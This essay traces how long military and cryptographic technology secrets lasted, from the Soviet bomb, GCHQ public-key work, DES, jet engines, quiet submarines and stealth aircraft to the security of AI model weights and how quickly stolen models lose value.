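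Fuchs had attended a conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 on the "Classical Super", the design Edward Teller favoured. In 1948 he gave the Soviets an account of it, and they set up two groups. One, under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich, received the stolen material and worked on a design it called the "tube". The other, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not see the material. Sakharov came up with the "layer cake", alternating layers of fissile material and fusion fuel, which became the Soviet bomb of 1953. Teller had thought of something similar, but Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, accepts the evidence of the Russian weapons designer German Goncharov that Sakharov's idea was original.

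American calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's design was wrong in every important respect, and Hans Bethe told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 that anyone who relied on Fuchs's information would fail in the same way. Soviet scientists kept working on the tube until early 1954, and it failed as Bethe had predicted.

Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the solution in the spring of 1951, which was to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel before igniting it. Soviet scientists reached the same idea about three years later. Fuchs had told them about compressing fuel with radiation, known as radiation implosion, but neither they nor the Americans saw its full importance in the 1940s. Goncharov concludes that by 1950 the Soviets had as many ideas as the Americans, partly from intelligence and partly from their own work.

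There is no sign that spies brought the 1951 idea to Moscow. In November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the Soviet leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had the same principle, but thought it likely from the size of their explosions. The Soviets seem to have learned most from those explosions. After Mike they were not sure that the Americans had tested a fusion bomb. By the next big American test, Bravo, on 1 March 1954, Soviet aircraft were collecting fallout. The samples showed that the weapon was thermonuclear, and the scientists dropped the tube and soon found the design that worked. According to Holloway, they learned from the fallout that something much better than the tube existed, but did not deduce the design from it.

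American decisions also affected how urgently the Soviets worked. In the summer of 1949 Soviet scientists recommended a full hydrogen bomb programme, but Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test and still had not acted five months after it. When newspapers reported Truman's decision of 31 January 1950 to develop the weapon, Beria asked for draft decrees at once, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. The Soviets would probably have built a hydrogen bomb anyway, since two groups had been studying it since 1948, but they started the expensive part in response to the American announcement.

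Truman had been reacting to the Soviets. Oppenheimer's advisory committee opposed the hydrogen bomb, but the bomb's supporters prevailed by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. The United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen programme until August 1953.

### Britain and the Atomic Energy Act

Congress wrote atomic secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act moved the programme from the Army to a civilian commission and created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons or their nuclear material, whoever had produced it. It barred American officials from sharing this information with other countries, including allies.

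Britain lost more than any other ally. British physicists had shown that a bomb was feasible and urged the Americans to take it seriously. A British team had also worked at Los Alamos. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue the partnership after the war, but few members of Congress knew of this when they voted. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the work, and Britain tested the bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

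Britain tested its first atomic bomb more than five and a half years after deciding to build one, while the Soviet Union tested its first four years after Stalin's order. The British had learned much of the design lawfully by helping to create it. The Soviets got it from spies and spent far more on the industry needed to make a bomb. In these two cases, speed depended more on how much each government was willing to spend than on how it had obtained the secrets.

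The Act probably did little to delay the Soviet Union. Fuchs had given the Soviets the plutonium bomb's design in 1945, and he left Los Alamos in the summer of 1946, as Congress was finishing the Act. The Act may have kept later American work from him when he returned to research in Britain, but he was arrested in 1950, a year before the main idea for the hydrogen bomb emerged. The United States resumed full cooperation with Britain only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

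### What the United States did with the lead

The American government tried once to use its monopoly to bring the bomb under international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned before the controls were set up. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the monopoly lasted until the first Soviet test in August 1949.

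Holloway finds it striking that the two governments held no substantive talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and that June. He once shared the physicist Niels Bohr's hope that telling Stalin about the bomb early could lead to cooperation, but he no longer does. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, though Truman might have reduced some of the mistrust by speaking more frankly in July 1945.

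James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, hoped the bomb would give him leverage over Moscow. Stalin expected this and decided to concede nothing under pressure. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He also thought the United States, which was sending its soldiers home, would not attack soon. According to declassified figures, the American stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949.

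The forecasts had overestimated how long the monopoly would last. Gordin notes that plans for diplomacy, demobilisation and the deployment of forces all depended on its length. When it ended early, Truman approved the hydrogen bomb within five months, and in April 1950 officials drafted NSC 68, a policy paper that called for a massive increase in military spending.

The United States used its later lead in hydrogen weapons to build more of them. Holloway puts the total explosive power of its stockpile at about 70 megatons in 1953 and thousands of megatons in 1957. According to a study he saw from the Russian weapons laboratory, the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with its 1953 arsenal, but its 1957 arsenal could have turned the country into a radioactive desert.

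## Cryptography discovered in secret

The Soviet Union had a detailed design for an atomic bomb in 1945 but still needed four years to build one, largely because it had to create an industry to make the plutonium. In cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, an idea can be the whole secret. Researchers made two such discoveries in secret in the early 1970s. Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key, and a team at the computer company IBM found a general method of attacking ciphers. Academics later discovered both ideas independently, so we can tell how many years each secret lasted.

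### Encryption without a shared key

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. For every pair in a network of 1,000 users to talk privately, someone had to deliver 499,500 keys safely. Cocks (2008) recalls in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* that this work was very labour-intensive in the 1960s and that growing networks raised real security worries.

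James Ellis of GCHQ assumed, like everyone else, that secret communication required a shared secret. Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after finding a wartime Bell Telephone report. It described a telephone line on which the listener adds noise while the other person speaks and subtracts it afterwards, so an eavesdropper hears only the noise. The two speakers share no key, and the scheme works because the recipient takes part in the encryption. Ellis wondered whether ordinary coded text could work the same way, and one night in bed he proved within minutes that it could in principle. His proof, which he wrote up in January 1970, relied on lookup tables too large for anyone to build. By his own account he was weak in number theory, so he left the practical method to others.

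Clifford Cocks supplied one on 20 November 1973, in a note of about a page. It uses the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is hard. Here is a toy example in the form now known as RSA:

1. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. She subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. She then picks two exponents whose product is one more than a multiple of 20. Here she takes 7 and 3, since 7 × 3 = 21.
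3. She announces 33 and 7 to everyone and keeps the exponent 3 to herself. (It is a coincidence that 3 is also one of the primes.)
4. The sender wants to send the number 4. He calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16.
5. The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the message.

An eavesdropper sees 33, 7 and 16. To find the private exponent he needs the 20, which requires knowing the two primes. Anyone can factor 33, but no one knows a practical way to factor a product hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, Cocks (1973) estimated that the users' work grows with a small power of the number of digits, and the eavesdropper's with the fourth root of the product. For a 100-digit product, that is very roughly ten million steps for the users and 10²⁵ for the eavesdropper. Mathematicians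 have since found faster methods of factoring, so users now choose much longer numbers. Cocks's version differs from RSA only in using the product, here 33, as the public exponent.

A couple of months later Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, proposed a scheme that relied on a different hard problem, and he later simplified it. In the simplified version, two people openly agree on a base *x* and a large modulus *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *x*ᵃ after division by *q*, and the other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and again takes the remainder. Both get the same value, the remainder of *x*ᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key.

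Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea in June 1976 and published Williamson's key exchange that November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed with RSA in April 1977. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used classified material.

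| Idea | Found in secret | Found in the open | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Method based on prime factors | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Method based on powers of a number | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
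| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to a working method. The academics had a working method five months after they first presented the idea, and RSA within ten months. Once the question was public, anyone who knew the right mathematics could try to answer it.

GCHQ gained little from its head start. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the first military device to use public-key cryptography, the STU-III secure telephone, appeared only in the 1980s, long after the academic work. The armed forces' trouble with keys had prompted the research, so they went about a decade without a solution that GCHQ had already worked out on paper. Doubts about the method's security may have contributed to the delay. Williamson noted in his 1974 paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using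 a Finite Field*, that the system was secure only as long as no one found a good way to solve the eavesdropper's problem. The best evidence of such security is that many capable people have tried to break a method and failed, but few can try when the method is secret.

The secrecy also continued after it had stopped serving a purpose. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA official concluded in an internal memo in October 1976 that the idea was no longer secret. GCHQ nevertheless kept its own role classified until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked how he had invented the idea, Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, he also told Diffie, "you did more with it than we did".

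### Breaking ciphers by comparing messages

IBM's secret grew out of a bank's request for a way to protect cash machines. The team's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES encrypts a 64-bit block with a 56-bit key in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with some of the key by XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The result then passes through eight S-boxes, fixed tables that each replace six bits with four.

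An attacker who doesn't know the key bits can't trace a message past the first S-box. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts two messages and follows only the difference between them. For example, the inputs 101100 and 111000 differ by 010100. XORing both with the key bits 011011 gives 110111 and 100011, which still differ by 010100 because the key cancels out.

The attacker then looks for unevenness in the S-boxes. When two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, for example, 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference. If the 16 possible output differences were spread evenly, each would come from two pairs. The attacker therefore has a one-in-four chance of predicting the output difference, and he can chain such predictions through the rounds. If the two encrypted messages differ as predicted, they probably followed the predicted path, and he can work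 out parts of the key from them.

IBM's designers knew all this by 1974. Coppersmith, who had been one of them, published the rules they had used against the attack in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). One rule capped the chance of any single S-box prediction succeeding at one in four. Others made sure that a change in one S-box would spread to more of them in neighbouring rounds. The team also identified the attacker's best path, which disturbs three adjacent S-boxes in every second round, and arranged the tables to make it as unlikely as possible. The path has a 35 in 8,192 chance of working each time, or about 1 in 234. An attacker who gets around four of the rounds must still succeed six times in the other twelve, which happens about once in 160 trillion tries.

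That is close to the number of chosen messages that the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir estimated they would need against full DES. The attacker would have to get a machine holding the secret key to encrypt over a million gigabytes of text he had chosen. In their 1990 paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, they had broken an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer.

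After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that works against many ciphers, weakening the American advantage over other countries. This secrecy led critics to suspect that DES contained a hidden weakness. The S-boxes were sound, but the critics were right to distrust the NSA, which had pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. The two settled on 56, which left 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 bits would have. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Users could not tell the helpful intervention from the harmful one until Biham and Shamir discovered the technique independently, and Coppersmith confirmed the rest of this account only in 1994.

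Working in secret also meant missing ideas that outsiders had. Coppersmith wrote that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have made DES more resistant to linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui had just developed. As far as Coppersmith remembered, the team had not used that rule.

### Why one secret lasted longer

The number of researchers explains little of the difference between three to six years and sixteen years. As late as 1982, the whole open field was a few dozen people publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). Much the same community worked on both problems, and DES was one of its obvious targets.

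Academics rediscovered GCHQ's secret before they found the attack behind DES, even though GCHQ had released nothing that hinted at its discovery. The DES tables were public, and by 1976 Hellman and several colleagues had used them to work out some of the design rules, but not the attack those rules were meant to resist.

A better explanation is that people outside had a reason to ask Ellis's question. Hellman could see that businesses were connecting their computers and would need to protect the traffic between strangers. When Inman took over the NSA in 1977, he thought almost nobody except governments and drug dealers bought encryption, and had to travel to California to learn why the academics cared.

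IBM's use of differential cryptanalysis in designing DES probably helped to hide the method. The designers had strengthened DES against it, so anyone who tried it there would have found that it hardly worked. Some of the ideas became public in 1988, when Bert den Boer attacked a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. A defence can conceal a secret in a way that a weapon cannot. A strong S-box looks like any other table of numbers, whereas every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible after the bombing of Hiroshima.

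These intervals all measure the time until public rediscovery, so they are upper limits on how long the holders had the ideas to themselves. Soviet cryptographers may have had either idea earlier and said nothing. Schneier points out that even the NSA's claim to have known about public-key cryptography before the academics did is unproven.

### The attempt to control publication

The NSA tried for several years to stop public research on cryptography from growing. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. That October Hellman presented two students' papers for them at a symposium, because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution. No prosecution followed.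 The Patent Office also ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison, then withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

Inman also had a bill modeled on the Atomic Energy Act drafted to restrict cryptographic research, but an internal NSA history called the bill "dead on arrival". The NSA had one other opportunity to restrict the research, because it reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation for cryptography grants. Its officials had every reason to look for important results, but they approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the same history, the proposal was too general for anyone to notice the threat.

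A voluntary scheme remained, under which researchers sent the NSA their papers when they submitted them to journals. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and the authors settled both cases with the agency. The NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" might slip past. The scheme lasted about a decade. Diffie and Landau (2002) call the effort to control research a dramatic failure and say that the government then turned to controlling the use of cryptography. Inman later said that the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared because foreign governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he expected.

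### Security by accomplishment

The dispute over cryptography was part of a larger one about scientific openness. Early in 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, twice warned scientists that the government might restrict them if they did not restrain themselves, according to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982). That year a panel under Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, examined how much the Soviet Union gained from open American science. The National Academies published the panel's findings, known as the Corson report, as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

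The panel found a serious flow of technology to the Soviet Union, but no one could show it a documented case in which open scientific communication had caused a critical loss. Spies, equipment purchases and illegal trade mattered more. The panel recommended "security by accomplishment" over security through secrecy, meaning the country should rely on making discoveries faster than its rivals. Restrictions would slow American scientists, let errors go uncorrected and drive good researchers out of the affected fields. Its example of the benefits of openness was the transistor, which American researchers shared freely in the early 1950s and which gave the country a long lead in electronics.

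It would allow limits on university research only if a technology met four conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

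GCHQ's work shows how hard the last condition is to check, since neither Diffie and Hellman nor most of the officials dealing with them could have known who else had the idea.

The panel knew that openness would pass findings to the Soviet Union, but accepted the risk because American industry could turn research into products faster, and because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and cut off from their own scientists. The case for openness is weaker against a rival that absorbs new methods quickly, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. The panel also doubted that the system for reviewing cryptography papers would suit many other fields, because cryptography had few researchers and an agency that understood their work.

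It was more willing to protect tacit knowledge, which it called know-how, than published science, because a visitor can acquire know-how only by working alongside a team for a long time. It therefore suggested that agreements in the few fields that met all four conditions could keep nationals of certain countries out of particular government-funded projects without barring them from campuses or classrooms.

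## Jet engines, quiet submarines and stealth aircraft

After 1945, the kind of know-how that the Corson panel was willing to protect gave the West military leads in jet engines, quiet submarines and stealth aircraft.

### Jet engines

Britain gave up its lead in jet engines by selling them to the Soviet Union. In 1946 the government agreed to let Rolls-Royce export the engines, and the company delivered 25 of its powerful Nene and 30 of the smaller Derwent. Soviet jet fighters at the time used copies of wartime German engines with less than half the Nene's thrust. Soviet engineers took the Nene apart and copied it without a licence. The first MiG-15 flew with a Nene in December 1947, and in November 1950 MiG-15s appeared over Korea, where only the American F-86 Sabre could match them. Soviet designers were already testing their own jet engine, so the sale saved them time on something they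 would probably have built anyway.

China has found engines much harder to copy, even though it has had far more of them to study. From the early 1990s it bought Su-27 fighters from Russia, and it later assembled them under licence, still using Russian engines. Its own engine of that class, the WS-10, took more than twenty years to develop and came into wide use only around 2010.

The Nene was simple compared with modern fighter engines. In a modern engine, the gas that reaches the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades survive because the maker casts each one as a single crystal of a nickel alloy, with channels inside for cooling air. Cutting up a blade reveals its shape and composition, but not the temperatures and timings the foundry uses to make good blades consistently. A copy that is nearly right may also be useless. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study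 military technology, point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with one engine.

### Quiet submarines

During the Cold War the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines by their noise, using sonar on its own ships and a network of microphones on the ocean floor. American submarines were much harder to hear, partly because their machinery stood on a platform that kept its vibration from reaching the hull, a technique called rafting. USS Thresher, which entered service in 1961, was the first American submarine to use it. According to Owen Cote's history of submarine hunting, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets probably adopted rafting only with the Victor III class of 1978.

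American analysts had predicted quieter Soviet submarines for twenty years. One told Congress that his colleagues had staked their reputations on the Delta class being quiet, but it was no quieter than its predecessors when it went to sea in 1976. The delay was partly a choice. Miasnikov, in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, writes that the Soviet navy of the 1960s cared more about speed than about hiding. By his figures, doubling a submarine's speed raises its noise by 18 decibels, which multiplies the sound power by about sixty.

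John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, may have changed Soviet minds. He began selling secrets to Moscow in about 1967, recruited others, and continued until his arrest in 1985. According to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, his ring let the Soviet Union decipher secure US Navy messages from 1967 to 1984. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he and his associate Jerry Whitworth also had access to reports on how American submarines performed against Soviet ones.

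*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) states as fact that Walker's material warned the Soviets that the Americans were tracking their submarines by propeller noise. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) only suggests a similar account, in which the Soviets had known Western silencing methods for years and applied them once Walker's reports forced them to accept how noisy their boats were. If so, the most damaging secret was about the Soviets' own submarines. The dates neither confirm nor rule this out. Ten years passed between Walker's first sale and the first Victor III, which is slow for a reaction but plausible for designing and building a new class.

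#### The propeller machines

Once a submarine's machinery is quiet, its propeller noise makes it detectable. The sail and control surfaces disturb the water flowing past the hull, and each blade makes a low-frequency pulse as it cuts through the disturbed water. Blades that curve backwards enter this water more gradually and so make less noise, but a shipyard has to cut them very precisely. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, made two-storey milling machines that could do this, moving along nine axes at once. COCOM, through which the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to communist countries, let companies sell the Soviet Union only machines that moved along two axes or fewer at once.

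In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviets four of the nine-axis machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines and the software for designing propellers. Toshiba told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting two-axis machines for an electric utility in Leningrad. The sale included a good deal of know-how. Wrubel reports that Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. In 1983 Toshiba sold the Soviets four more machines, with five axes.

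The scandal broke in the American press in April 1987, and large estimates of the damage followed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, an anonymous Pentagon official said a secret intelligence assessment had estimated that the Soviets gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that restoring the American advantage would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London. Senator Jesse Helms told Congress that NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale, but from only 10 miles after it.

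Several facts count against giving the machines so much credit:

- The Victor III went to sea three years before Toshiba signed its contract, and the US Navy found it much quieter than expected.
- Soviet yards had launched the first boats of the still quieter Akula class by mid-1984. The Moscow manager of the trading firm that arranged the sale said that the nine-axis machines were ready for use only that autumn. King's College London has two of them installed by December 1983, which is still late for a submarine launched the next summer.
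- American officials later came to think that the Soviets had used the five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers, according to Wrubel. The five-axis machines were all working only by late 1984.
- Toshiba was not the only supplier. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

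The Pentagon also had a motive to exaggerate. In the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an analyst who had worked on the affair recalled that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the findings to argue for sharp increases in submarine funding. Naval analyst Norman Polmar told The Christian Science Monitor that American officials were looking for any explanation other than Soviet time, effort and money.

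Polmar thought it highly unlikely that the machines had helped to quiet the Akula. His argument from dates is weaker than it looks because, as the U.S. Naval Institute observed, a navy can replace a propeller on a finished submarine. Cote credits the machines. He notes that in 1984 the head of the US Navy named propeller noise as one of the things his forces still had to listen for in quiet submarines, which implies that the Soviets had already dealt with much of the machinery noise. The machines therefore probably helped with the last large source of noise, after the Soviets had reduced the others largely on their own. The seven to ten years refer only to propeller noise, and the American lead in quieting as a whole shrank by less.

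### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft reflect very little radar energy back to the transmitter. This depends mostly on their shape, and to design it engineers must calculate how radar waves scatter from edges. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published a method for this in 1962, but the Soviet Union did not use it. The US Air Force had his work translated in 1971, and a Lockheed engineer soon wrote a computer program based on it.

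Lockheed's secret test aircraft flew in December 1977. The first operational stealth aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and the Pentagon admitted its existence only in November 1988. Secrecy kept the aircraft out of public view for eleven years. The lead lasted much longer, because no other country had a stealth aircraft in service for almost three decades after the admission.

During those decades rivals obtained hardware and data. On 27 March 1999 a Serbian missile battery shot down an F-117 near Belgrade, using an old radar with a wavelength of about two metres, against which stealth shaping works less well. Croatia's military chief at the time said in 2011 that Chinese agents had bought pieces of the wreck from farmers. In 2009 American newspapers reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35, a newer stealth fighter. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman,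 pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to steal data on US military aircraft.

China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, flew on 11 January 2011 and entered service in 2017. The F-35 data could not have helped the first prototype much, because designers settle an aircraft's basic shape years before it flies, but they could have used it in later versions. The wreck came early enough to help, but the aircraft was a 1970s design made of flat panels, and the J-20 looks nothing like it. Early J-20s used Russian engines.

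The length of the American lead in stealth aircraft depends on which aircraft is the starting point. China's J-20 entered service 34 years after the F-117 but only about 12 years after the F-22, the first American stealth aircraft built for air combat. The F-22 is the closer match to the J-20, although the gap between their service dates does not measure how good each aircraft is.

### Complexity as protection

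Many scholars of international relations assume that a rising state has an "advantage of backwardness": it can catch up cheaply by copying what richer rivals paid to develop. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this is no longer true of advanced weapons, whose complexity they say has grown exponentially. A modern fighter has a vast number of parts that must work together, and a small fault in one can compromise the whole aircraft. Building one takes experienced people in many industries, and much of what they know is tacit, so spies cannot copy it. In *War on the Rocks*, the Gillis quote a former US defence secretary, Ashton Carter, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". The Gillis conclude that by the time a follower has the industry to use a stolen design, copying saves it little time or money.

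As evidence, the Gillis compare German and Chinese efforts to match a rival's weapons. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all others obsolete, in 1906, and Imperial Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. China struggled for far longer to match American stealth fighters, even with the internet, global trade and cyber-espionage. The Gillis used this comparison in The Washington Post to answer officials who feared that China could achieve dominance through theft.

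The comparison is imperfect because Germany in 1906 was one of the most advanced industrial countries in the world, while China in the 1990s was not. Some of the difference between three years and several decades must therefore come from the followers' starting points rather than the growing complexity of weapons.

The political scientist Robert Farley made a different objection in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He accepts the argument for systems that draw on a wide range of industries, but notes that much of the military technology that spreads between countries, such as cruise missiles, is considerably easier to master. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded that year in the journal that had published the Gillis' article.

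Others give espionage more weight. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, China's weapons improved mainly because of better manufacturing and access to foreign technology, through both trade and spying. This can be reconciled with the Gillis' view, since theft does little for a country that cannot build what it steals and becomes more useful as the country's own industry improves. The think tank CNAS (2019) warned that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might match American military technology. J-20s with Chinese engines have since entered service, so complexity delayed China for a long time but did not stop it.

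The Toshiba affair was an exception. The Soviets could not have built the milling machines, but the U.S. Naval Institute observed in 1987 that the machines, unlike most smuggled technology, were extremely useful without being copied, because one or two could make enough propellers to matter. The machines already contained the seller's know-how. Stolen model weights would likewise be useful to a thief who could not have trained the model. A stolen training method is closer to the F-35 data, because the thief needs the skill to use it. Chinese AI companies already have that skill, so a lack of tacit knowledge would hinder them much less in using American AI methods than it hindered China's engine makers.

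### How long secrets last

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, considered how long classified information generally stays secret. Its chairman was the physicist Frederick Seitz, one of the forecasters of the Soviet bomb, and Edward Teller was a member. The task force thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and found it more reasonable to assume that others would learn it in as little as one. Asked directly, it guessed that tightly controlled information might stay secret for five years on average, but advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. Writers often cite its conclusion as a rule that secrets last one to five years, which is more optimistic than the text. "Between one and five years" appears only in a recommendation about how soon documents should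 become public automatically.

These were the judgements of experienced people, not measurements. They fit the atomic bomb, whose secrets reached Moscow within months, better than cryptography, where GCHQ and IBM kept secrets for between three and sixteen years. The task force also cited hydrogen weapons as evidence that secrecy fails, saying that neither Britain nor China was long delayed in developing them. China tested one in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb but almost fifteen years after the United States tested a hydrogen weapon.

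The task force's advice on what to keep secret has held up better than its estimate of how long secrets would last. It wanted basic research and most early development to be open, and thought the amount of classified technical information could be cut by perhaps 90 per cent so that officials could guard the rest properly. It considered secrecy most useful close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and during development, before many people had handled the finished system. Even then, it warned that a lead would be temporary "unless each advance is followed by another".

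The task force also thought secrecy was harming American research. Laboratories doing highly classified work had growing trouble recruiting the best scientists, and one member predicted that if this continued, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre in ten years. The task force believed that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing had grown greatly after 1946, when the government released its wartime research in both fields. Some members favoured complete openness, even if the United States acted alone, but the group judged this impractical for the time being.

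### The military cases compared

Each lead in the table runs from the leader's first success to the follower's nearest equivalent. The figures in the last four rows are rough because the follower's first version was seldom as good as the leader's. In most cases where the lead lasted ten years or more, the follower lacked the necessary manufacturing or had not tried hard to catch up. Differential cryptanalysis is the only one of these cases in which the follower lacked an idea.

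| Secret | Length of the lead | How it ended | What held the follower back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (US, Soviet Union) | 49 months | Soviet test of a copied design, 1949 | Shortage of uranium; the need to build a plutonium industry |
| Hydrogen bomb (US, Soviet Union) | 3 years | Soviet test of an independently found design, 1955 | Years of work on a design that could not succeed |
| Encryption without a shared key (GCHQ, academics) | 3 to 6 years | Independent discovery, 1976–77 | Few people had asked the question |
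| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM, academics) | About 16 years | Independent discovery, 1990 | The idea itself, which a well-defended cipher helped to hide |
| Nene jet engine (Britain, Soviet Union) | About 3 years, from first run to first MiG-15 | Lawful sale, 1946–47 | Less advanced engine design |
| Modern fighter engines (US, China) | Three decades or more | Long Chinese development, with foreign engines to study | Turbine materials, casting and reliability |
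| Quiet submarines (US, Soviet Union) | About 17 years, from Thresher to Victor III | Soviet quieting programme, perhaps prompted by Walker's material | Preference for speed; precision manufacturing |
| Stealth fighters (US, China) | About 12 years, from F-22 to J-20 | Chinese programme, probably with some stolen data | Engines, software and experience in making stealth aircraft |

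## Guarding model weights

Stolen model weights, like the Toshiba milling machines, can be used by a thief who could not have made them. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), training GPT-4 took the equivalent of one chip running for thousands of years and cost a reported $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense, but still needs chips to run the model and its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent for about 750 words.

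The thief also escapes the developer's control. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, pointed out that whoever steals the weights can strip out the safety training and use the model for anything. A developer can close a rival's accounts if it catches the rival training on its outputs, but it cannot revoke access to stolen weights.

Weights are easier to guard than methods in one respect, their size. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes. Copying two terabytes in a month takes a steady rate of about 0.8 megabytes a second, so a data centre that caps its outgoing traffic well below that rate would delay a thief by many months. Someone can memorise a method that fits on one page and leave with it, which is why RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats methods as a separate problem.

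### How a stolen model ages

Someone who steals a model's weights gets that model but not the ability to build the next one. The training code, the data and the record of failed experiments stay with the developer, so the stolen copy falls further behind every month that the developer continues its work. A stolen model saves its new owner the time they would otherwise have needed to build an equal one, which is the forward-looking gap.

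IFP expects Chinese organisations to have an equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview by the end of 2026, while scaling01 projects March 2027. By these estimates, a copy stolen on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff first had the model, would have saved a Chinese company ten to twelve months, and a copy stolen on 1 October would have saved it three to five.

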